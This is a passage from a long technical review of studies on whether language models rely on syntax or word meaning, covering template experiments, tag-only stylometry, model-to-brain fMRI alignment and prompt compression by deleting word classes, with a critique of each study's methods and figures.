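| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between | 0.53 | 0.44 |

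Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, because the models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms. The results for random-word prompts are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of that claim. These prompts have the same tag sequence as the exact prompts, yet accuracy was only 0.24, no higher than with random words in another relation's template. This held at all three sizes, for both instruction-trained and base models. If the models could tell what kind of answer to give from the tag sequence alone, the familiar sequence should have raised accuracy.

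The antonym result may be due largely to words that stayed the same. The antonym prompt in the table keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with", four of the nine words after "Paris", while the random-word prompt keeps only "to". Switching from antonyms to random words therefore changes the function words as well as the content words, so we can't tell from the drop from 0.90 to 0.24 which change mattered more.

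The antonyms also don't clearly reverse the meaning. To "lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative that means, if anything, that Paris and France are connected. Another antonym prompt, "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to", comes closer to reversing the meaning, but it has no obvious correct answer.

The prompts had little meaning for the syntax to override. They mentioned only a vague association, so a model could not tell from their meaning whether to name a country, a capital or a type of place. For "United Kingdom", the expected answer was "London", and "England" counted as wrong. Only the form of the prompt indicated the kind of answer required, so a model had to learn that form to do well.

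The cross-domain prompts better support the paper's main argument. With exact wording, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when the same pair appeared in another relation's prompt, even though the two prompts meant nearly the same thing. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France should have answered correctly both times. Some errors also fit the new prompt. For example, when a prompt from the "instance of" relation mentioned Catalonia, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The models had clearly learned to link the form of a prompt to a type of answer.

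That form includes particular words as well as tags, because each relation's prompt had its own wording. The paraphrases help a little here because they keep the meaning but change the sentence structure. The one in the table also keeps the words "a fundamental association". The smallest model scored 0.53 on paraphrases and 0.91 on synonyms, so structure probably did affect its score. The gap was much smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.84 on paraphrases and 0.93 on synonyms.

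A tag sequence could still contribute when the rest of the prompt looks normal. To test this, a researcher could keep the function words and randomise only the content words, as in "Paris is bleakly frozen to squeeze a purple happiness with". If accuracy stayed near 0.90, the function words and tag sequence together would be enough. If it fell to about 0.24, the antonym prompts must have worked because their content words were close to the originals.

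Shaib and colleagues also argue that models may rely more on syntax when the meaning is unclear. They cite the 13-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.37 on antonyms and 0.51 on synonyms when the template changed. But by their own logic, a smaller loss should indicate less reliance on the template. The base model of the same size lost about the same on both.

### Tests on existing models

They next looked for the same pattern in models that they hadn't fine-tuned, using prompts from FlanV2, a large collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On tweets that the model had to label as positive, negative or neutral, these were some of the results:

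| Model | Synonyms, in-domain | Synonyms, cross-domain | Random words, in-domain | Random words, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The drops on synonyms are large, but "in-domain" has a different meaning here. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates each model had learned for which task, so they counted a prompt as in-domain if the model answered its exact version correctly and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that answers a prompt correctly is likely to do so again after a few synonym swaps, and a model that answers it incorrectly will probably still get it wrong. Almost any model that is sensitive to wording would therefore show a drop, whether or not it had linked templates to subject areas.

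Some of these scores also seem to come from very few prompts. All of Llama 4's in-domain scores on the tweets are multiples of one-sixth, and all of GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one-eighth. Only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on this data, and the paper calls its conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. It did not test reasoning models.

Some antonym prompts reversed the question, as in "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", but the original label was still scored as correct, so a model that took account of the "not" would lose marks. In two of the three printed examples, GPT-4o-mini apparently ignored the negation and gave the original label. However, it could have recognised the task from the words "attitude", "positive" and "negative" without using the tag sequence.

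On a version of SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with random-word instructions and 0.44 with synonym instructions. Neither meaning nor syntax easily explains this difference. The premise and hypothesis were still readable, so the model may have guessed the task from them.

### Telling authors apart by words or tags

Writing style offers a different way to compare particular words with tag sequences. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* describes small GPT-2 models, each trained from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of text by one of eight novelists. The test was whether each model predicted an unseen book by its own author better than books by the other seven. On intact text, the model trained on the right author always did best.

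The researchers then trained new models on three altered versions of the books. The first replaced each function word with a single marker, the second did the same to each content word, and the third replaced every word with its tag. The third version resembles the labels Pasquiou and colleagues used, but without the information about phrases.

| Training text | Authors identified, strict threshold (p < 0.001) | Authors identified, usual threshold (p < 0.05) |
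|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Tags only | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The published counts match the strict threshold, which requires a difference large enough to occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Under either threshold, function words identified two more authors than tags did. This suggests that an author's choice of function words, such as "upon" instead of "on", is more distinctive than the sequence of word classes. The paper calls the overall difference between the two significant, but its p-value is 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

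The results varied by author. Function words clearly distinguished L. Frank Baum, Ruth Plumly Thompson and F. Scott Fitzgerald, while tags barely did. For Jane Austen, tags worked well and function words didn't.

Austen's result is possible because the function-word text lacks some information that the tag text has. It shows which function words appear but uses a single marker for every other word, which hides whether that word was a noun, a verb or an adjective. The tag text shows the class of every word but none of the words themselves. Because the two versions differ in both respects, the gap between them doesn't measure the contribution of particular words alone. The function words also came from a general-purpose list in the software library scikit-learn, which includes a few content words, such as "fire" and "system".

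The tag models may also have had too little training. The researchers trained each model until its loss fell to 3.0, a level they chose by reading samples of ordinary text. Guessing evenly among 36 tags gives a loss of about 3.6, so a model could reach 3.0 after learning little more than how common each tag is. If the researchers stopped training the tag models at that point, the models might have identified more authors with longer training.

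A cleaner comparison would keep the function words and replace each content word with its tag, so that "The sick child closed the big door" became "The ADJ NOUN VERB the ADJ NOUN". The only difference between this text and the tags-only text is the identity of the function words. If both sets of models trained for long enough, any advantage for the models that saw the function words would come from those particular words.

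## What does an experiment show when it varies word order, word classes and meaning together?

Most of the experiments so far made only one or two kinds of change to a text. They also used different texts, models and scores, so it's hard to tell whether losing function words does more damage than losing word order. Kauf and colleagues altered the word order, word classes or meaning of the same 627 sentences in 16 ways and scored every version by the same method. The score measures how well a model's internal state predicts the brain activity of people who read the sentences, not how well the model performs a task.

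### Predicting a brain scan from a sentence

The functional MRI (fMRI) scans came from an earlier study, in which people read short passages on topics such as beekeeping, one sentence at a time. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag several seconds behind brain activity. Kauf and colleagues used data from ten people. Five had read all 627 sentences, and the others had read one of two sets, with 384 and 243 sentences. Each person read each sentence three times, and the researchers averaged the three responses in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. They kept only voxels that responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words, about 1,355 per person.

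The language model was GPT-2 XL, which represents a sentence as a list of 1,600 numbers at each of its 48 layers. For every voxel, the researchers fitted a linear map from these numbers to the brain's response:

predicted response = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀h₁₆₀₀

The h's are the model's numbers, and b and the w's are constants chosen to fit the responses to 80% of the sentences. The researchers used the map to predict the responses to the other 20% and correlated the predictions with the real responses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers rotated the sentences so that each was in the test set once, took the median correlation over voxels and then over people, and reported the result for the best layer.

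The participants always read intact sentences, and only GPT-2 XL received the altered ones. A high score for an altered version therefore means that the model's state still contains enough information for the map to predict the participants' response to the original sentence.

GPT-2 XL scored 0.35 on intact sentences. Scans are noisy, so even an ideal model would score well below 1. Kauf and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score at 0.32 by predicting one person's responses from other people's. The model scored slightly higher than that, so the estimate is evidently rough.

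### The scores

These are the main results:

| Text given to GPT-2 XL | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Intact sentence | 0.35 | – |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 | 17% |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
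| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| Random sentence from the dataset | 0.01 | 98% |

Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match between model and brain depends mainly on word meanings and much less on syntax. Reversing a sentence removes almost all normal English word order, yet it reduced the match less than keeping only the nouns did.

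The paraphrases suggest that the exact words aren't essential either. ChatGPT wrote them, with some editing by the researchers. For example, "conserve local plants" became "conserving regional vegetation". On average, only 46% of the words overlapped with the original, but the score fell by only 11%. A shared topic wasn't enough for a high score, since another sentence on the same topic scored only 0.11.

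The effect of syntax looks larger when the correlations are squared, which gives the share of variation that the predictions explain. By that measure, reversing the words removes roughly 40% of what the model explained, and deleting the function words removes 36%. Keeping only function words still removes far more, about 97%.

Two other versions separated words that often occur together, such as "local" and "plants". This lowered GPT-2 XL's score by 16–20%, about as much as ordinary swaps did. In an earlier experiment, the brain's language areas had responded to scrambled sentences as strongly as to intact ones, as long as neighbouring words could still combine. Kauf and colleagues suggest that the model may partly reconstruct the original sentence because it has access to every exact word, whereas people soon forget exact wording.

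### What the controls rule out

Lists of random words, matched in length to the sentences, scored 0.03, so the map needs more than the right number of words. Grammatical, meaningful text isn't enough either, since random sentences scored 0.01.

Versions made of random nouns scored 0.04, while versions made of the same number of the sentence's own nouns scored 0.21. The number of nouns therefore doesn't explain the noun-only score, so the particular nouns must matter. The function-word versions might have scored badly only because they were short. The low score for random nouns can't rule this out, since shortness could have lowered both scores. The 0.21 for the sentence's own nouns is better evidence against this explanation, because those versions were short too.

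To check whether unfamiliar input had caused the losses, the researchers also trained the map on cut sentences instead of only testing it on them. They tried both kinds of training with and without the passage's earlier sentences as context. The ranking of the versions was similar in all four designs, with an average correlation of 0.84 between designs. Training on cut sentences adapts the map to them but doesn't change GPT-2 XL, which had trained only on ordinary text, so some of the losses could still come from how the model processes broken English.

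In one of the four designs, random word lists scored unexpectedly well, as did random sentences. The researchers had trained the map on random word lists and given GPT-2 XL the earlier lists from the same "passage" as context. Two lists from one passage therefore shared some of their context, which could raise the map's score when one was in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Changes inside the model

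To find out why some changes lowered the brain score more than others, Kauf and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL's representation of each altered sentence with its representation of the original. In the last layer, the similarity was 0.95 after one swap, 0.66 when only the nouns were kept and 0.39 for a random word list. Across all versions and layers, this similarity correlated with the brain score at 0.72.

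That correlation is partly built into the method. The researchers trained the map on intact sentences, so if an alteration barely changes the model's state, it can barely change the map's predictions. The correlation confirms that deleting content words changes the model's state more than reordering does, but it isn't independent evidence about the brain.

They also measured how hard each version was for GPT-2 XL to predict, word by word. Versions harder to predict tended to lose more of their brain score, with a correlation of 0.58. This analysis excluded the versions that replaced the whole sentence, leaving only 14 data points, so a few extreme versions could account for much of the relationship.

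### When whole passages are held out

The random-list result points to a problem that also affects the main scores. Kauf and colleagues split the data by sentence, so the training set usually included neighbouring sentences from a test sentence's passage. fMRI signals change slowly, so responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. A map can therefore predict the response to a sentence fairly well using only information about which passage it comes from.

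When Kauf and colleagues held out whole passages instead, the score for intact sentences fell from 0.35 to about 0.10. They note that this test is also harder because the map may have to predict responses to sentences on a topic, such as beekeeping, that was absent from its training data. Dividing the data by sentence gave 0.26 even when the model processed each sentence without context, so shared context isn't the main cause of the drop.

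Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, tested how far the slow signal could explain such scores. They built a baseline that has no information about language but assigns similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. When they divided the data by sentence, this baseline predicted the scans about as well as GPT-2 XL or better, and it accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained. When they held out whole passages, the baseline necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL still predicted the scans to some extent.

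The choice of split also changed which layers did best. Early and late layers scored highest when the researchers split the data by sentence, and middle layers scored highest when they held out passages. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that had split the data by sentence, and note that only Kauf and colleagues had clearly said so.

This could explain much of the ranking in the table. Content words usually identify a passage in any order, because "beekeeper's" and "pollen" are unlikely to occur together in another passage, while function words such as "in every to that" could come from almost any text. A map that mainly recognised passages would therefore lose little from reordering, more from keeping only the nouns and nearly everything from keeping only function words. The random lists and random nouns can't rule out this explanation, because they don't identify the passage either.

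The sharp drop from replacing a sentence with another from the same passage (0.31) to replacing it with one on the same topic (0.11) also fits this explanation, but the first figure is inflated. Kauf and colleagues exchanged sentences only within each test set, which often contained just one sentence from a passage, so about 54% of the sentences stayed in place. They repeated the test with larger test sets, which reduced this to 17%, and report that the main pattern stayed the same.

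Hadidi and colleagues gave their models only the sentences that people had read, so they didn't test how the altered versions would rank with whole passages held out. Their results weaken the evidence for Kauf and colleagues' conclusion without showing that it is wrong.

### Words, syntax and simpler features

An earlier paper from the same group supports part of that conclusion. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, held out whole passages and tested how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could reproduce. They added the features in steps:

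| Features | 384-sentence set | 243-sentence set |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus syntax | 89.9% | 97.8% |

To represent syntax, Feghhi and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's vectors over 100 sentences with the same structure but different words. Adding word vectors raised the share by 42 and 29 points, while adding syntax raised it by only 4 and 5. But syntax came last, so the gain from words already included anything that both could predict. Because a sentence's words and structure overlap a good deal, adding syntax before the words might make it look more important.

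The shares also describe a small total. With whole passages held out, GPT-2 XL explained only 3–4% of the variation in the responses.

Hadidi and colleagues later compared words and syntax more directly by testing each against sentence position and word rate alone. Those two features accounted for about 55% of what the word vectors predicted and over 80% of what the syntax vectors predicted. Adding word vectors significantly improved predictions in 7.6% of voxels. For syntax, the paper reports 0.00066%, which would be less than one of the 13,553 voxels, so the intended figure may be 0.066%, or about nine voxels. With either figure, words have a clearer effect than syntax, but Hadidi and colleagues judge the dataset unsuitable for separating the two because both overlap so much with simpler features.

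Features such as sentence length probably don't explain all of the match between models and brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) used the 243-sentence set and found that only models trained on human language matched the scans. A model trained on something else could still encode a sentence's length, so length alone is unlikely to explain why only those models matched. The result doesn't show whether words or syntax are responsible, since a model learns both from human language.

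### Is it meaning rather than syntax?

Even if the ranking held under a stricter split, it would not show that syntax matters little, because none of the 16 versions removes both word order and function words. The reversed sentence still contains every function word, and the content-word version keeps the original order. The content-word version of the beekeeping sentence reads "it is beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen", with "it" and "is" kept because the study counted pronouns as nouns and "is" as a verb. If word order and function words often provide the same information, removing only one of them will do little harm. A version with only content words, in scrambled order, would have tested this.

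The brain signal may also hide effects of syntax, because each response covers a whole sentence, whereas readers work out its structure word by word. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that faster recordings, such as those from electrodes inside the skull, might reveal a larger role for syntax. Other fMRI results suggest that the signal does reflect syntax to some extent. Pasquiou and colleagues found that both their content-word models and their grammatical-label models predicted activity throughout the brain's main language areas.

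A linear map also uses only some of what a model represents. GPT-2 XL might rely heavily on syntax to predict the next word, but if that information doesn't help to predict the scans, the map won't use it. The experiment therefore shows more about what the model and the scans have in common than about what the model uses.

The results also depend on the sentences used. In most of them, as in most ordinary text, the words alone make the meaning fairly clear. Kauf and colleagues expect structure to matter more in sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where any of the three people could fill any role.

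### The same words in different roles

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, ran a new scanning experiment with sentences of this kind. Thirty people read 108 sentences in six sets of 18, and the sentences in each set shared most of their words. One set included "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and versions in which the director, the cameraman and the equipment swapped roles. The sentences appeared in random order, which avoids the problem of neighbouring sentences coming from the same passage.

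The researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were to the two sentences in each pair and correlated this with the similarity computed from several models. Over all 5,778 pairs, transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2, matched the brain data no better than an average of word vectors, which ignores word order. In most pairs the sentences use different words, so the words are enough to tell them apart.

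The 918 pairs within the six sets gave a different result. This table also compares the models with similarity ratings from a separate group of people:

| Model | Correlation with scans | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Word vectors compared role by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Averaging the word vectors makes two sentences with exchanged roles look almost identical. The scans for such pairs were less alike than those for pairs that differed by a few added words, which produced the negative correlation. The best model compared the sentences role by role, matching the doer in one with the doer in the other. So syntax does seem to affect the scans when the words can't distinguish the sentences. The small effect of word order in Kauf and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to their choice of sentences.

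The correlations with the scans are weak, however, and people's own ratings barely correlated with them at all, so a model that fits the scans well doesn't necessarily capture meaning as people judge it. The raters compared two sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't represent sentences as the brain does, but they don't claim that the models miss sentence structure. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same 918 pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than that of any model in the table. A model can evidently use information about who did what to whom in its answers even when the vectors that researchers compare with brain scans barely reflect it.

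## What happens when word classes are cut from prompts to large language models?

GPT-4 rated those sentence pairs from a written instruction, with no extra training. Researchers who cut words from prompts like this mostly want to save money, since providers charge by the token, and few try to separate syntax from meaning. As in the earlier tests, a high score shows only that the model didn't need the missing words, and a low score may just reflect odd-looking text.

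A prompted model can't adapt to cut text as a fine-tuned model can, but it may be large enough to work out some of the missing words. Researchers can also cut words from each part of a prompt separately. Keeping only the nouns and verbs of "Is this review positive or negative?" leaves "Is review", which no longer states the task, even if the review is intact. Chokshi's software lets users protect parts of a prompt, but Chokshi's experiments cut words from the whole prompt. Adeyemi and colleagues kept a short general instruction intact and cut words from the rest.

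### Accuracy on cut questions

Adeyemi and colleagues tested eight models on five benchmarks. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Model and task | Intact | Level 1: most function words deleted | Level 2: nouns, verbs and numbers | Level 3: nouns and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, school maths | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
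| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, school maths | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no questions | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4, multiple-choice science | 90.5 | 56.1 | 24.5 | 12.7 |

The scores at levels 2 and 3 may be misleading. Random guessing would get about half the yes/no questions right, but GPT-4o got 5.7%. The instruction didn't specify a format, and the scoring program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find an answer. A model that responded to a string of nouns by asking what the user meant would therefore score zero.

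Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the maximum reply length at each level, from 400 tokens for intact questions to 150 at level 3. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to commonsense questions averaged 147 tokens at level 3, so most of them probably hit the limit.

Level 1 is more informative, at least for models that did well on intact questions. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% on intact commonsense questions because the program found an answer in only 3.7% of its replies.) On school maths at level 1, GPT-5.4 lost 9% of its score, GPT-4o lost 17% and the much smaller Qwen model lost 40%. GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, which may have helped it work out what was missing.

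These losses don't measure reliance on syntax. "Cut the price by $5" and "cut the price to $5" both become "cut price $5" at level 1, which deletes the preposition that shows whether $5 is the discount or the new price.

An even simpler explanation for GPT-5.4's large drop on multiple-choice science is that the filter may have deleted an option's label. Adeyemi and colleagues say their filter keeps the letters labelling the options, but a tagger could easily mistake the label "A" for an article, which level 1 deletes. When they tried LLMLingua-2, a program that learns which tokens to drop, it deleted these letters, and accuracy on this benchmark fell to 6–7% in all three models they tested.

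Shorter questions didn't always save money either. At level 1, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but produced 18 more, and the cost rose by 15%.

### Similar answers and correct answers

Chokshi compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to 1,242 intact prompts with its answers to shortened versions. The main measure was BERTScore, which matches each token in one answer to the most similar token in the other. Identical answers score 1.

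| Change to the prompt | Tokens saved | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.9% | 0.978 |
| Delete articles and auxiliaries | 12.2% | 0.937 |
| Delete stopwords | 29.6% | 0.913 |
| Keep only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, question words and negations | 35.2% | 0.910 |
| Replace long words with shorter synonyms | 0.2% | 0.909 |
| All eleven techniques | 40.3% | 0.876 |

Stopwords are very common words on a fixed list, mostly function words. The part-of-speech step saved nearly six percentage points more than deleting stopwords, with almost the same BERTScore. The two steps remove many of the same words, but the part-of-speech step also deletes most adverbs and can keep auxiliaries that the tagger labels as verbs.

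Replacing words with synonyms changed the answers about as much as deleting a third of the prompt. Many of the replacements were poor, such as "family" for "house", so the answers probably changed more because the meaning changed than because the models prefer particular words.

Chokshi protected question words and negations from deletion because losing "why" or "not" can change what the user is asking for. This is sensible in a product, but it means the experiment can't show how much the model relies on either.

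The results by task come from a different setting, which deletes stopwords and a few filler phrases but doesn't use parts of speech. The last column compares whole answers by meaning, again with 1 as the maximum:

| Task | Tokens saved | BERTScore | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 32.5% | 0.929 | 0.916 |
| Code | 26.3% | 0.928 | 0.884 |
| General questions | 34.5% | 0.922 | 0.903 |
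| Summarisation | 27.7% | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| Classification | 17.2% | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Information extraction | 25.6% | 0.916 | 0.846 |
| Maths | 30.2% | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| Closed questions | 28.0% | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| Factual multiple choice | 28.9% | 0.907 | 0.863 |
| Creative writing | 36.0% | 0.904 | 0.834 |
| Commonsense | 34.8% | 0.880 | 0.674 |

These scores show only that the answers changed, not that they became wrong. A different story can be just as good, so the low scores for creative writing aren't necessarily a problem. In the commonsense task, the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short scene. Chokshi suggests that the deleted words had helped to establish the scene. That is plausible, but the new answers could be right.

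Maths has the opposite problem, because a worked solution with one wrong number can still be very similar to the right one. Chokshi concludes that GPT-4o-mini usually reached the same answer, but most of the maths questions come from the benchmark on which GPT-4o lost 15 points of accuracy at Adeyemi and colleagues' level 1. The two results look contradictory mainly because Chokshi compared wording, while Adeyemi and colleagues checked answers.

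### Filling the gaps

In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) give another reason to be careful with BERTScore. They deleted words from BBC news passages and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to restore the text. Their main word-level method chose which words to delete by frequency, not part of speech.

The restored passages contained 72% of the original named entities, such as people and places, when half of the text was left, but only 27% when a tenth was left. BERTScore fell only from 0.93 to 0.85 between the two. Zou and colleagues warn that fluent text in the right genre scores above 0.8 regardless of its content. They used a different version of the measure from Chokshi, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Chokshi's 0.88 on commonsense questions is clearly weaker evidence that the meaning was preserved than it seems.

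At the half-text setting, Gemini restored about a third of the deleted entities. It also made mistakes, in one case turning "general election" into "general Kennedy". Such errors are easy to miss because they replace a name, number or negation with another that fits the grammar.

If a model can reconstruct a deleted word, the deletion may not show how much the model relies on that word. But filling the gap with the wrong word can harm the answer more than leaving it empty. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting half the words at random raised the share of answers with invented content from 18% to 53% on short questions.

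### Short questions and long documents

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Removing every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, but removing every "a" harmed it somewhat. *LLM-Microscope* tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on exam questions and on a task that hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Study | Words deleted | Task | Score |
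|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Microscope* | Articles | Exam questions | Down 0.6–1.5 points |
| *LLM-Microscope* | Stopwords | Exam questions | Down 3.0–6.5 points |
| *LLM-Microscope* | Stopwords | Facts in a long text | Down 4.0–8.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random half of all words | School maths | From 33.7 to 3.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random half of all words | Questions on a long document | From 14.9 to 14.6 |

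The last two rows differ so much partly because a maths problem usually gives each number once, while a long document repeats itself and contains much irrelevant text. The score on long documents was also low to begin with, so it couldn't fall far. A method that kept the text most relevant to the question doubled it to 30.1. Cutting a long prompt can therefore help by removing distractions, an effect that has little to do with word classes.

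The effect of removing function words doesn't depend consistently on prompt length. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a given common word did more harm in long prompts. In *LLM-Microscope*, deleting articles from the long texts lowered one model's score by 3.4 points and left another's essentially unchanged.

*LLM-Microscope* also tests a more selective deletion, in which GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation it judged safe to remove. On the long texts, two of the four models did slightly worse after this edit than after the removal of all stopwords and punctuation. GPT-4o may have dropped or changed other material while copying out thousands of words, or the difference may be due to chance.

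Both studies suggest that models may use function words to store context, so these words could matter for reasons other than grammar or meaning. In *LLM-Microscope*, researchers trained a model to reconstruct earlier text from the internal vectors of a single token. This worked best with determiners and punctuation and worst with nouns. They propose storage as the explanation, and Zhang and colleagues speculate along similar lines about "a". If they are right, deleting "the" also deletes a place where the model stores context. Replacing each article with a meaningless token would test this, because the model would still have a token there to use for storage.

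### Deleting words from written reasoning

Adeyemi and colleagues also left the question intact and told the model to write its answer in the same reduced styles. On school maths, GPT-4o scored 91.5% with full sentences, 95.6% without function words and 88.9% with only nouns, numbers and symbols. Applying the same reductions to the question had lowered its score to 74.4% and 5.8%, respectively.

A filter removes words from someone else's question whether or not they are needed to answer it, whereas a model that has read the full question can keep the necessary information in its notes and, in maths, replace several words with an equation.

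Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, deleted tokens from reasoning that a model had already written. At each step, they removed the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer. Mathematical symbols lasted longest, pronouns and other referring words went early, and grammatical fillers went at about the average rate.

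The answer didn't necessarily depend on the fillers, because deleting "of" can make the next word in the reasoning less predictable without changing the answer. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür considered only the probability of the answer, the differences between most types of token shrank. They also measured accuracy in other, weaker models trained on the shortened reasoning, so those scores measure what the weaker models could learn from it rather than what the original model needed.

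A token's importance also changed as the text got shorter, so a single deletion can't establish a fixed importance for it. Rankings from the full text predicted later deletions less well than rankings from partly shortened text. For example, if a total appears twice, either mention can be deleted, but the other then becomes essential.

### The next word and the whole answer

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares a word's effect on the model's next word with its effect on the whole response. The researchers tested two Qwen and two Gemma models by deleting one word at a time. In one example, deleting an "and" 17 words earlier changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". Their probabilities before the deletion were 14.4% and 12.1%, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order.

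Deleting "16" from a problem about 16 eggs may not affect the first word of the solution, but it will probably change the answer.

For the whole response, Jiang and colleagues used:

influence of a word = |L without the word − L with the word|

L is the average log-probability per token of the model's original response. Because L is an average, a large change in the probability of one important token can barely affect it. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and deleting a word from the prompt lowers the probability of the final number from 0.9 to 0.05 but affects nothing else. The word's influence is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 200, or about 0.014, far below the 0.1 that Jiang and colleagues required to count a word as influential. A word can also score highly because deleting it changes the wording of the response, even if the answer stays the same.

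They then looked for the most influential prompt word that the model judged irrelevant, erased the information stored at that word and had the model answer again. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths, this changed the final answer in 23% of the cases where they found such a word. Wrong answers became right in 13.5% of cases, and right answers became wrong in 4.6%. The erased words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and, surprisingly, negations, which Chokshi had deliberately protected.

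Asking a model whether deleting a word would change its output is a poor substitute for deleting the word. Among words whose deletion did change the next word, the models answered that it would not for 11% to 80%, depending on the model and benchmark. Their answers about whole responses are harder to interpret, because the prompt included the claim that words like "the" are almost always filler.

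Jiang and colleagues also erased a fixed list of prepositions and discourse markers in the same way. School-maths accuracy rose by 3.5 points in both Qwen models, barely changed in the smaller Gemma model and fell by 4.8 points in the larger one. Even that fall is smaller than the losses of 8 to 31 points in the table of cut questions. The two tests used different models and word lists, and they also removed the words at different stages. Jiang and colleagues erased them after the model had read the prompt, when the vectors of later words could already contain information from the erased ones. Their result shows how little these models needed to look back at these words while answering, but it doesn't show whether they could have answered the questions if the words had been missing from the start.
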